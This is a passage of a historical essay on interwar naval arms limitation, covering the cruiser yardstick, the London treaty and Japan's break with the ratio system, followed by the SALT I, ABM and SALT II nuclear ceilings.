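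Churchill firmly opposed parity, but he did not believe Britain needed 70 cruisers. He doubted that every route needed a patrol, and as finance minister he did not want to pay for so many ships. In 1929 a new British government lowered the figure to 50 cruisers and 339,000 tons, well below the 400,000 tons its predecessor had refused, although the empire's sea routes were no shorter. *N* was whatever number a government judged it could defend to its admirals and voters.

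### The yardstick

The failure at Geneva strengthened the American case for building more cruisers. In December 1927 the chairman of the House naval committee proposed 71 warships, including twenty-five 10,000-ton cruisers. Peace groups campaigned against the programme, and the committee cut it to 15 cruisers and one carrier. Some congressmen said they would have opposed even these if Geneva had succeeded. In 1928 a British and French plan to limit heavy cruisers but not light ones angered Washington, and Congress passed the bill in February 1929. *Naval Race* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938) records that the act called for starting five cruisers a year for three years. With the eight from 1924, the United States now had 23 heavy cruisers built, under construction or authorised. Britain had started only one of the three cruisers it had planned for 1927–28.

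At a State Department meeting that same month, Admiral Jones, who had been furious with the British at Geneva, proposed a way round the deadlock. His formula would value a light cruiser with 6-inch guns against a standard 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns. In April Gibson presented the idea at the League of Nations' disarmament talks in Geneva. The formula, which became known as the yardstick, would measure ships in "equivalent tonnage", taking account of their size, age and guns.

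Braisted gives the values that the American admirals used. Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. Sailors could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, so it delivered the same weight of shells, and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. Jones reckoned that a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of a 20-year life, while the General Board said 50 per cent.

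Multiplying a ship's tonnage by these factors shows roughly how much it would count. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns counts as 10,000 tons, and a new 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns as 5,760. A 20-year-old ship of 5,000 tons with 6-inch guns counts as 2,880 tons on Jones's scale and 2,400 on the Board's. For twenty such ships, the two scales differ by 9,600 tons, almost the tonnage of a new heavy cruiser.

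The yardstick was politically attractive because it would count Britain's many small and ageing cruisers at less than their actual tonnage. Britain could keep more ships and more actual tons than the United States, and both governments could still call the result parity. On that basis, the existing British cruisers and the American building programme might both fit under the 300,000 tons that Gibson had proposed in 1927. The offer also gave both governments a reason to talk again. Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister in the spring of 1929, suspended work on two cruisers. According to Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*, President Hoover held back three.

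Through that summer, the American admirals used the yardstick to judge each British offer without telling the British the values they used. MacDonald thought one large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones, whereas Jones's figures make a new 10,000-ton ship worth about 1.7 new ships of 6,000 tons. Each estimate suited the country it came from. MacDonald's would have allowed the Americans fewer large cruisers, while Jones's counted small cruisers nearly in full, so Britain would have used up its allowance sooner. MacDonald compared the two governments to the fox and the stork in the fable, who each served dinner in a dish that only the host could eat from.

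By early September the British had come down to 50 cruisers, 15 of them heavy, but they would allow the United States only 18 heavy cruisers. On 11 September Hoover met the General Board at the White House and asked for figures that his admirals would certify as parity under the yardstick. The Board argued that the British had abandoned the yardstick, and held out until after eight that evening. It then accepted the British total of 339,000 tons but insisted on 21 heavy cruisers. Secretary of State Henry Stimson later recalled that Jones had dismissed the yardstick as camouflage during the argument.

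The General Board had never trusted the method. It considered plain tonnage the most reliable measure and pointed out that the values for age and guns were matters of opinion. Jones himself warned that a ship's value also depended on who owned it. A short-range cruiser was worth more to Britain, which had bases all over the world, than to the United States. Hoover and Stimson also lost enthusiasm for the idea because they feared a technical debate would distract the public and encourage other countries to bargain in pairs. On 3 February 1930, at the London conference, British and American leaders agreed that a yardstick was impossible.

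Instead, they bargained directly over the ships. The American delegates gave up three of the 21 heavy cruisers, or 30,000 tons, in exchange for another 35,000 tons of new ships with 6-inch guns. At that rate, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 0.86 of a ton of heavy cruiser, well below Jones's 0.96. The London treaty then set separate ceilings for the two types, so it didn't need a formula for converting one into the other.

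## The 1930 tightening and Japan's rejection of the ratio

The London treaty of April 1930 was the only naval round to tighten earlier limits. It capped the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines and required the three largest navies to give up nine more battleships. Less than seven months after the signing, a gunman shot the Japanese prime minister who had accepted the treaty. Four years later Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty system.

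The leaders of 1930 wanted an agreement more than their predecessors had in 1927. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, naval cuts looked like the easiest way to save public money after the stock-market crash of October 1929. The leaders had also learned from the Geneva talks to put senior civilians above the admirals. MacDonald led the British delegation himself, Stimson led the American one, and Hamaguchi Osachi, Japan's prime minister since 1929, sent former prime minister Wakatsuki Reijiro.

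### What the treaty tightened

The three powers extended the Washington ban on new capital ships from November 1931 to the end of 1936 and agreed to dispose of five British ships, three American and one Japanese. That left Britain and the United States with 15 each and Japan with 9, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of committee testimony, records Rear Admiral William Moffett's view that the United States would otherwise not have matched Britain in battleships until 1942. The treaty also widened the definition of an aircraft carrier to include ships of any size, because the Washington ceiling had not covered carriers of 10,000 tons or less.

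The new ceilings on smaller ships, in tons, were these:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan, US = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100 |
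| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75 |

These ceilings constrained some navies more than others. Japan had about 78,000 tons of submarines and had to give up a third of that. The United States had few modern cruisers, so its cruiser ceiling was more like a target to build toward. Fanning concludes that the treaty restricted very little and even allowed the Americans to expand. That is fair for American cruisers, but too harsh for the treaty as a whole, which cut battleships and limited the total tonnage of ship classes that previously had no such limit.

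The ceilings applied to the tonnage each navy had in service on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. Until then, a navy above a ceiling only had to come down to it gradually. The rules on new construction were stricter. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* allowed a party to start building only the ships it needed to reach its ceiling or to replace those near the end of their official lives, which were 20 years for a modern cruiser and 13 for a submarine.

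### Sixty per cent on paper

Hamaguchi's cabinet had set its demands on 26 November 1929. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists them as 70 per cent of American tonnage in auxiliary vessels overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and no cut in submarines. The Americans soon accepted something close to the first demand. Heavy cruisers were harder to agree on, because both navies thought these ships would decide a Pacific war after the battleships.

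The Americans wanted 18 heavy cruisers. Japan already had 12, which was two thirds of the American number but only 60 per cent of the tonnage, because some of the Japanese ships were well under 10,000 tons. Saito Hiroshi, a Japanese diplomat, suggested to Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office that the Americans keep their right to 18 but postpone the last three. Senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, turned this into a schedule under which the United States would finish 15 ships by 1935 and could complete the other three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively.

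| Year | American heavy cruisers (tons) | Japan's 108,400 tons as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 150,000 | 72% |
| 1936 | 160,000 | 68% |
| 1937 | 170,000 | 64% |
| 1938 | 180,000 | 60% |

The treaty would expire after the second row. Japan could therefore have close to 70 per cent while the treaty lasted, and the Americans could tell the Senate that they had held Japan to 60. Vice-Admiral Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the vice-minister of the navy, defended the compromise in Tokyo by arguing that it amounted to 10:7 whether or not the Americans admitted it, and that Japan could ask for more at the next conference.

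The date of that conference weakened his argument. The powers were to meet in 1935, when the United States could have all three postponed cruisers under construction and Japan's share would be about to fall. The compromise therefore delayed the quarrel until the Japanese navy would have the most reason to reopen it.

American officers disliked the treaty too. In the Senate abstract, 19 of them preferred cruisers with 8-inch guns and four preferred 6-inch guns. Several explained that beyond about 16,000 yards, a 6-inch shell's splash is too small for gunners to see and use to correct their aim. Admiral Jones wanted the larger ships to protect a 6,000-mile supply line to the Philippines. Under the treaty, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. If it replaced all three, its cruiser total would be 339,000 tons, the same as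 Britain's.

Yet five American admirals, including William Pratt, the senior naval adviser at London, partly supported the Japanese claim. According to Fanning, they testified that at 10:7 the American fleet could still protect Hawaii without operating in Japanese waters. If both governments had wanted only to defend their own territory, 70 per cent might have satisfied them.

The British knew more about these arguments than the visiting delegations did, because British codebreakers were reading both American and Japanese messages. Stimson had stopped American codebreaking in 1929. Two of the British intercepts, published by Aberystwyth University, show that naval headquarters in Tokyo demanded firmness in the opening weeks and that the Japanese delegation was ready to compromise near the end.

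### The fight in Tokyo

In March 1930 Kato Kanji, who had wept over the 60 per cent ratio in 1921 and was now chief of the Naval General Staff, took his objections to Hamaguchi. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Castle passed on a Tokyo newspaper's account of the meeting, in which Kato said that Japan had already surrendered parity, that 70 per cent was the least it could safely accept, and that the Americans should make the next concession. He then suggested a political treaty covering the Pacific and relations over China. In 1921 Kato Tomosaburo had offset a low ratio with a freeze on fortifications, and his old opponent Kato Kanji may have been looking for a similar exchange, but no such treaty followed.

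Hamaguchi thought failure in London would start an arms race Japan could not win. He went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty quickly. Kato gave way, and members of the delegation in London came to blows over the decision.

The cabinet had overruled the naval staff but had no admiral of Kato Tomosaburo's standing to defend its decision. Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister, was in London, where he kept quiet for fear of being blamed if the conference failed. Hamaguchi was acting navy minister in his absence, so Yamanashi attended the decisive cabinet meeting only as a witness, without a vote. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* lists Fleet Admiral Togo, who had approved the ratio in 1921, among the treaty's opponents.

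Kato's supporters then turned a dispute about cruisers into one about the constitution. The emperor held supreme command of the armed forces, and the chiefs of staff could report to him without going through the cabinet. The dispute was over whether fixing the size of the fleet counted as command, on which the staff advised him, or as ordinary government, on which the cabinet did. The naval staff, the opposition Seiyukai party and right-wing groups accused Hamaguchi of usurping the emperor's right of command by signing the treaty despite the chief of staff's objections. If they were right, no civilian government could accept a naval limit that the staff opposed.

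At first Hamaguchi seemed to be winning. In May the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) reported from Tokyo that the cabinet's action was the most important step so far in breaking the political power of the army and navy. Much of the public supported Hamaguchi, as did Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne. He forced the treaty through the Privy Council, and Japan ratified it on 2 October 1930.

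To calm the navy, Hamaguchi's cabinet had promised extra money to make up for the treaty's supposed defects. Kato lost his post in June but became a military councillor, which kept him on active service and able to influence events. Six weeks after ratification, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year. Over the next few years, Kato's faction drove the officers who had supported the treaty out of influential positions, leaving few who could help a later cabinet as Yamanashi had helped Hamaguchi. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the split back through the 1920s, when the Navy Ministry ran the policy of limitation and opposition grew in the Naval General Staff.

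In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. The invasion broke the Nine-Power Treaty, one of the 1922 political agreements that had made the naval ratio tolerable to both sides. In that treaty, the Washington powers and four others had promised to respect China's independence and territory. The invasion also stirred up public opinion in Japan. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria. From mid-1933 the navy campaigned openly to regain control.

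### From 70 per cent to parity

When the powers met in London in October 1934 to prepare for the next conference, Japan dropped its demand for 70 per cent and asked for a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for all the main navies. Matsudaira again represented Japan, now alongside Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

An American statement of 1936, reproduced by ibiblio, describes the proposal as changing 5:5:3 to either 3:3:3 or 5:5:5. In capital ships, 3:3:3 would have required the United States and Britain to give up 40 per cent of their permitted tonnage, while 5:5:5 would have let Japan add two thirds to its own. Saito, who had suggested the cruiser compromise in 1930, was now ambassador in Washington. *Japan to Act*, on Papers Past, reports him as saying that Japan would discard half its navy under a common maximum. A ceiling at half Japan's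 capital-ship tonnage would have required the United States and Britain to give up 70 per cent of theirs.

The United States objected to equal fleets because of distance. By the US Navy's rule of thumb, an American fleet equal to Japan's would have only seven-tenths of Japan's strength in the western Pacific. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, described this as the difference between equality of armament and equality of security. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, accepted that every nation had a right to equal security but denied that equal navies would provide it. Japan could have replied that the view of security behind the ratio assumed the American fleet had a legitimate reason to be in the western Pacific.

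The delegates also argued about prestige. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* records that on 31 October Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, said he found it hard to see how a smaller navy hurt Japan's standing. The delegates discussed whether new naval technology had upset the 1922 balance, and whether Japan meant to keep cooperating with other powers or act alone.

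On 29 December 1934 Japan gave formal notice to end the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and to ban or sharply limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which would have spared it from appearing to leave alone, but none agreed. The sender of an American telegram from that month, in the U.S. State Department's papers, advised against punishing Japan for something it had a legal right to do, and thought its illegal act had been violating the Nine-Power Treaty.

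The full conference opened in December 1935 with less senior political involvement than in 1930. Roosevelt sent Davis and the chief of naval operations instead of cabinet members, and Stanley Baldwin, now prime minister, did not take part, although MacDonald had in 1930. On 15 January 1936 Admiral Nagano Osami restated the demand for a common upper limit, the other delegates explained their objections, and the Japanese announced that they were withdrawing. Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* reports that the decision surprised nobody and brought some relief. A Japanese spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing equality and said that Japan did not intend to build up to the British level.

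Japan remained bound by its existing limits after walking out. The Washington and London treaties both ran until 31 December 1936, so for nearly a year Japan could not legally begin a new battleship, exceed its carrier tonnage or its 12 heavy cruisers, build ships above the agreed sizes or fortify the islands covered by the freeze. One part of the 1930 treaty had no expiry date. It forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop.

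### The powers outside the bargain

France and Italy had signed most of the 1930 treaty but not Part III, which contained the tonnage ceilings. Italy wanted parity with France, and its foreign minister, Dino Grandi, said that if he accepted the French terms he would be shot at the first station across the border. France refused parity because it had coasts and colonies well beyond the Mediterranean and feared Italy's growing militancy.

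A French fleet large enough to stay ahead of Italy's would also have narrowed Britain's lead over France, and Britain would then have needed a larger fleet than it had agreed with the Americans. France might have accepted a smaller fleet in return for a British promise of military help. MacDonald would not give one, and Hoover would not even agree to consult in a crisis, so the other three powers reached their agreement without France and Italy.

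Article 21 allowed a party to exceed its own ceiling if it believed that new construction by an outside power threatened its security. It had to tell the other parties by how much and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase. The article set no maximum, and each party judged its own needs.

In June 1935 Britain made a separate agreement allowing Germany a fleet equal to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's. Under the treaty ceilings, including those for battleships and carriers, this came to about 420,000 tons. Germany's share of battleships would be 183,750 tons, more than the 175,000 that France had accepted in 1922. The limit would also rise with the British fleet, so if Britain built more ships to meet a threat from Japan, Germany would be entitled to more ships in Europe.

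A year later Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it should have scrapped. A question to the navy minister in Hansard (1936) shows that the United States and Japan were unwilling to discuss the idea. In July Britain announced that it would keep the destroyers anyway. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) traces the American and Japanese responses to Article 21. The Americans replied that they would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount, and Japan claimed a matching increase in destroyers and submarines.

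The correspondence in the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* runs from April to 30 December, the day before the limits expired. According to the Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936), Britain was also keeping five light cruisers, and Japan was keeping 15,598 tons of submarines beyond its limit. That was more than half the submarine tonnage Japan had given up in 1930. By the one day when the ceilings applied in full, all three parties had claimed the right to exceed at least one of them.

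Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, concludes that the system's breakdown showed how vulnerable limits are when they leave out some countries and weapons. The events of 1936 support his point about countries, though the amounts were small and the ships mostly old. Outside powers weakened the limits in their last year, but they do not explain why Japan left, because it had given notice six months before the Anglo-German agreement.

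### The treaty without ratios

The American, British and French delegates stayed in London and signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* on 25 March 1936. It set no ratios or total tonnages, so it avoided the question over which Japan had left. It limited the size and guns of individual ships, banned new heavy cruisers until 1943, and required each party to announce its building programme every year. A party also had to give the details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. These disclosures might have reduced the fear of secret building, but only among governments that had joined.

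The escape clauses were broader than in 1930. A party at war could suspend its obligations. If a country outside the treaty built a ship beyond the treaty's limits, any party could also exceed them after three months of consultation. A more general clause let a party depart from its announced programme if circumstances changed. The United States invoked the escape clause in April 1938, as Papers Past's *Naval Force* reports, while Japan was keeping its designs secret. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons per battleship unless another European power exceeded that limit.

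### The ratio or the empire

Japan officially blamed the ratio, and the order of events gives that explanation some support. Kato Kanji had opposed the ratio since 1921. The dispute over supreme command and the shooting of Hamaguchi both came before the invasion of Manchuria, so expansion there cannot have caused the navy's revolt. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, years of bargaining over naval strength had also turned fleets into a measure of national status. The ratio, which planners had once defended on technical grounds, became a public statement of Japan's rank.

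But the ratio does not explain why Japan's demand grew. In March 1930 Kato had called 70 per cent the minimum for national security, and the treaty gave Japan 69.75 per cent overall. By 1934 the Japanese navy wanted 100 per cent. In between, Japan had taken Manchuria and had to defend it against American disapproval. The United States had also begun to build. For years it had stayed below its permitted strength, so Japan's actual ratio was better than the treaty's. In 1934 Roosevelt persuaded Congress to authorise more than a hundred ships over eight years, which would bring the actual ratio down to the treaty's.

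Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving was rational from the navy's point of view, because by the mid-1930s the limits did endanger Japan's security as admirals understood it. He blames a political system that let the navy impose that view on the government. The contrast between the two conferences fits his account. In 1930 a prime minister could still overrule the naval staff, though the consequences were severe. By 1934 his party was out of power and the navy had removed the officers who might have helped a successor do it again.

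Expansion in Asia therefore explains the break itself better than the ratio does, although the ratio had created the faction that carried it out. A slightly more generous treaty might have weakened that faction. A full 70 per cent in heavy cruisers would have given Japan another 17,600 tons, less than two ships' worth, and deprived Kato of his best argument in 1930. By 1934 a concession of that size would have achieved nothing, because Japan was asking for equality. With the Japanese army in Manchuria, Britain and the United States thought equality would give Japan control of the western Pacific.

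## Equal limits for unlike nuclear forces in SALT I and SALT II

Japan left the naval treaties because it would no longer accept lower limits than its rivals. In 1972 the United States accepted a lower limit in SALT I, which let the Soviet Union keep 38 per cent more missile launchers. Much of the bargaining over the next seven years was about replacing these unequal limits with equal ones.

### The freeze of 1972

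Official American commentary on the *Interim Agreement* describes the five-year freeze, which covered only missile launchers, as a holding action. The table's launcher figures come from that commentary and the agreement's protocol. The bomber and warhead figures come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* by Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987), who made their own bomber estimates and took the warhead figures from Pentagon reports.

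| 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Missile launchers in total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Bombers (not limited) | 457 | 157 |
| Warheads and bombs (not limited) | 5,700 | 2,500 |

Each side could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers one for one. The United States could go from 656 to 710 by giving up its 54 Titan missiles, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950 by giving up 210 older launchers.

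The Soviet total included launchers still under construction. An American intelligence estimate on The Black Vault counted 1,527 land-based and 516 submarine launchers in service on 1 October 1972, about 300 fewer than the agreement allowed. Hughes had also counted unfinished battleships in 1921, which helped the United States, but this time the practice helped the Soviet Union. With bombers included and unfinished launchers left out, the two forces were almost equal at the end of 1972, when the United States had 2,167 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,207.

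The Americans also had nuclear-armed aircraft within reach of Soviet territory, both in Europe and on carriers, and their allies had missile submarines. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, declared that the *Interim Agreement* permitted the United States and its NATO allies 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers between them. He said the Soviet Union would claim a matching increase if the allies built more submarines than they already had or were building. Gerard Smith, his American counterpart, rejected this twice, and the two sides signed without settling the dispute.

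Nixon's officials defended the unequal totals by pointing to what each country was building. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 of them in five years, with more than 1,000 launchers. The United States could not have had a new submarine ready before 1978. On those figures, the freeze stopped a Soviet programme without blocking anything the Americans could have built in time.

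### The limit on defences

On the same day in May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptor launchers at each, and had no expiry date. One site could protect the capital and the other a field of missile silos at least 1,300 kilometres away. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each.

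The reasoning was that defences increase the demand for offensive weapons. Suppose a government wants to be able to land 200 warheads on its rival after suffering a first strike, and expects half its force to survive. It needs 400 warheads if the rival has no defences. If the rival has 200 interceptors that can each stop one warhead, the government needs 400 surviving warheads, and so 800 in total. Against 1,000 interceptors, it needs 2,400. Real interceptors were much less reliable, but a cautious planner would assume that the other side's worked. The rival, seeing the larger arsenal, would then want more interceptors. Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007) describes how competition in defences threatened to drive offensive competition higher still.

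A low, permanent limit on interceptors meant that neither side had to plan for a large defence. The United States also explicitly linked the ABM Treaty to limits on offensive forces. Smith stated that failure to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years could jeopardise America's supreme interests and justify leaving the treaty. The two sides had reached no such agreement by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

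MIRVs had been attractive partly because they could overwhelm interceptors, so the ABM Treaty removed one reason for having them. The negotiators agreed that no interceptor could carry more than one independently guided warhead, but they set no such rule for offensive missiles, so both sides could still fit those with MIRVs.

### More warheads on the same launchers

The launcher count also left out missile size, usually measured by throw-weight, the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can deliver. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, the Soviet Union had a four-to-one advantage in the throw-weight of land-based missiles, which the 1972 agreement did not directly control. The agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles to hold modern heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree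 on what "heavy" meant. SALT II later defined heavy missiles as those heavier than the Soviet SS-19, the heaviest light missile then in service.

Warheads were the largest omission from the limits. If a country with *L* single-warhead missiles refits *n* of them to carry *m* warheads each, its warhead total rises from *L* to *L* + (*m* − 1)*n*, while its number of launchers stays the same. The American land-based force followed this formula almost exactly. It had 1,054 missiles, but ten carried emergency radio transmitters instead of warheads, so it began with 1,044 warheads. Each three-warhead Minuteman III then added two.

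| End of year | Launchers | Minuteman IIIs | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,054 | 0 | 1,044 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 300 | 1,644 |
| 1974 | 1,054 | 450 | 1,944 |
| 1975 | 1,054 | 550 | 2,144 |

The increase at sea was much greater. The navy kept 656 submarine launchers throughout the 1970s but refitted 496 of them for MIRV missiles. Its submarine missiles carried 656 warheads in 1970 and, by Norris and colleagues' estimate, 5,120 in 1978, which matches ten warheads for each refitted launcher and one for each of the other 160. As with the treaty cruisers, both countries put their effort into what the agreement did not count.

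The Soviet Union began later and had larger missiles to work with. Its land-based launchers fell from 1,547 to 1,398 between 1972 and 1982, while the warheads on them rose from 1,547 to 5,862. The estimates for both countries' whole forces, including bombers, are these:

| End of year | US launchers and bombers | US warheads | Soviet launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
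| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,747 |
| 1978 | 2,086 | 10,832 | 2,557 | 5,562 |
| 1982 | 1,921 | 10,515 | 2,545 | 8,794 |

Over ten years, the combined number of launchers and bombers grew by 2 per cent, while the combined number of warheads grew by 87 per cent. The Pentagon's published figures are lower, at 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet warheads in January 1981, partly because they include fewer bomber weapons. The Soviet figures are also less certain, because Norris and colleagues assumed that most Soviet missiles carried the maximum number of warheads. In both sets of figures, the total rises steeply and the American lead shrinks.

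### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, attacked the agreements as soon as Nixon signed them. According to a telegram to the American delegation in Moscow, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he complained that they locked in the Soviet advantage in missile payload. He also expected them to speed up the technological arms race. He accepted that the United States had more warheads for the moment, but thought the payload advantage would matter more in the long run.

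Jackson proposed that Congress approve the agreement but ask the president to seek a permanent treaty that would not leave the United States with smaller intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. A Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) called it odd that the administration had backed this proposal to mollify critics of its own agreement. Congress approved the agreement on 30 September 1972 in *Public Law 92-448* (1972). Jackson's amendment did not alter the freeze, but American negotiators learned from it what Congress would accept in the next treaty.

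Jackson was right about the direction of the technology. By the end of 1982 the Soviet Union had about 8,100 warheads on missiles to America's 7,100, although American bombers still gave the United States more weapons overall. Equal numbers of launchers would not have prevented the Soviet lead in missile warheads, because it came from putting more warheads on fewer land-based missiles. Jackson's complaint about payload was more relevant to that danger than the remedy he proposed to Congress.

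The demand for equal numbers also made other bargains harder. In the summer of 1974, American negotiators tried to extend the unequal launcher limits for two or three years in return for a larger American allowance of missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). According to the record of a Vladivostok press briefing that November, held in the Ford Library, an American official said they had made some progress but struggled to decide how many extra launchers on one side should offset an advantage in multiple warheads on the other. Equal ceilings spared both governments that calculation. The admirals of 1929 had met the same difficulty when they tried to value a small cruiser against a large one.

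### The Vladivostok bargain

At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. SALT II later adopted these ceilings.

The American memorandum of their second day's conversation shows how much the politics of equality shaped the details. Brezhnev wanted to ban bombers from carrying missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometres. Ford offered to accept if the Soviet Union limited its heavy missiles with MIRVs to 200. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told Brezhnev that 200 or 300 would make no strategic difference, but that a limit would help politically in the United States. Brezhnev objected that the exchange would violate "equal security", because American bombers could then fire from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences. They dropped both restrictions, and Kissinger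 remarked that the weapons designers seemed to have won.

Soviet leaders gave up their demand to count American aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Firmage and Henry, in an early legal assessment, saw this as a short-term advantage for the United States and noted that the ceiling also left out British and French forces. In return, Ford agreed to stop using Rota, a base in Spain, for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983. As in 1921, a concession on bases helped one side accept the limits.

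At a news conference in December, a reporter asked Ford how he could call the agreement a cap when it limited neither throw-weight nor the number of warheads on each missile (*The Department of State Bulletin*, 1974). Ford replied that it limited delivery systems and that the United States could build larger missiles if it chose. He also spoke of an obligation to keep American forces up to the ceiling of 2,400. Norris and colleagues estimate that the United States then had 2,106 launchers and bombers in service, so the ceiling was also a target for the Americans.

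### Cruise missiles, Backfire and the step to 2,250

The two sides expected to turn the Vladivostok agreement into a treaty in 1975, but it took until June 1979. One cause of the delay was a difference in wording during the Vladivostok conversation. Ford had offered to count *ballistic* missiles on bombers. Brezhnev left out the word "ballistic" in his closing summary, which could therefore include cruise missiles, the small pilotless aircraft that the United States was developing. A later American paper, the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, proposed restoring the word and deleting a Soviet ban on cruise missiles at sea.

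SALT II counted bombers armed with cruise missiles of more than 600 kilometres' range towards the 1,320 limit. A protocol banned deploying such missiles on land or ships, but only until the end of 1981. Both sides could keep testing them with single warheads, so the protocol largely postponed the dispute.

The Backfire was a Soviet bomber that Moscow described as medium-range but American critics thought could reach the United States. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains the compromise, which left the aircraft outside the ceilings. Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a written promise not to give the Backfire intercontinental range, including by refuelling it in flight, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could add about 195 Backfires by the end of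 1985, when the treaty was due to expire, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it had that counted toward the ceilings.

The two governments declared these forces on the day they signed:

| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union | Ceiling for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 | |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 | |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
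| MIRV missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 | 1,320 |

Lowering the limit from 2,400 to 2,250 would have been the first reduction in the series of nuclear agreements, and both sides would have had to meet the new limit by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers and bombers, a tenth of its force. The United States would have had to remove 33, from a total that included several hundred B-52s already in storage.

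The limits on MIRVs were looser. Both sides could add to what they had, the Soviet Union by 568 launchers and bombers. SALT II did improve on the 1972 agreement by limiting how many weapons each launcher or bomber could carry, as well as the number of launchers. A new land-based missile could carry at most ten warheads and a submarine missile fourteen, and bombers could carry an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles each. But the treaty was still far from capping total warheads. A country that filled every category to the maximum could have had almost 17,000 on its 1,320 launchers and bombers, though nobody planned such a force.

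### Observed without ratification

SALT II needed approval from two thirds of the US Senate, where it already had strong opponents when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. After the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Ronald Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) explained that he had disliked the SALT agreements but had wanted mutual restraint while he negotiated reductions.

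Without a treaty in force, the Soviet Union did not make the planned reduction, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's judgement that both states honoured the terms until 1986 is only partly right. At the end of 1985 the Soviet Union still had about 2,500 launchers and bombers, some 250 above the lower ceiling. The informal arrangement did preserve much of the cap. The Soviet Union kept its land-based launchers at 1,398, and the United States stayed under 1,320 MIRV missiles and cruise-missile bombers.

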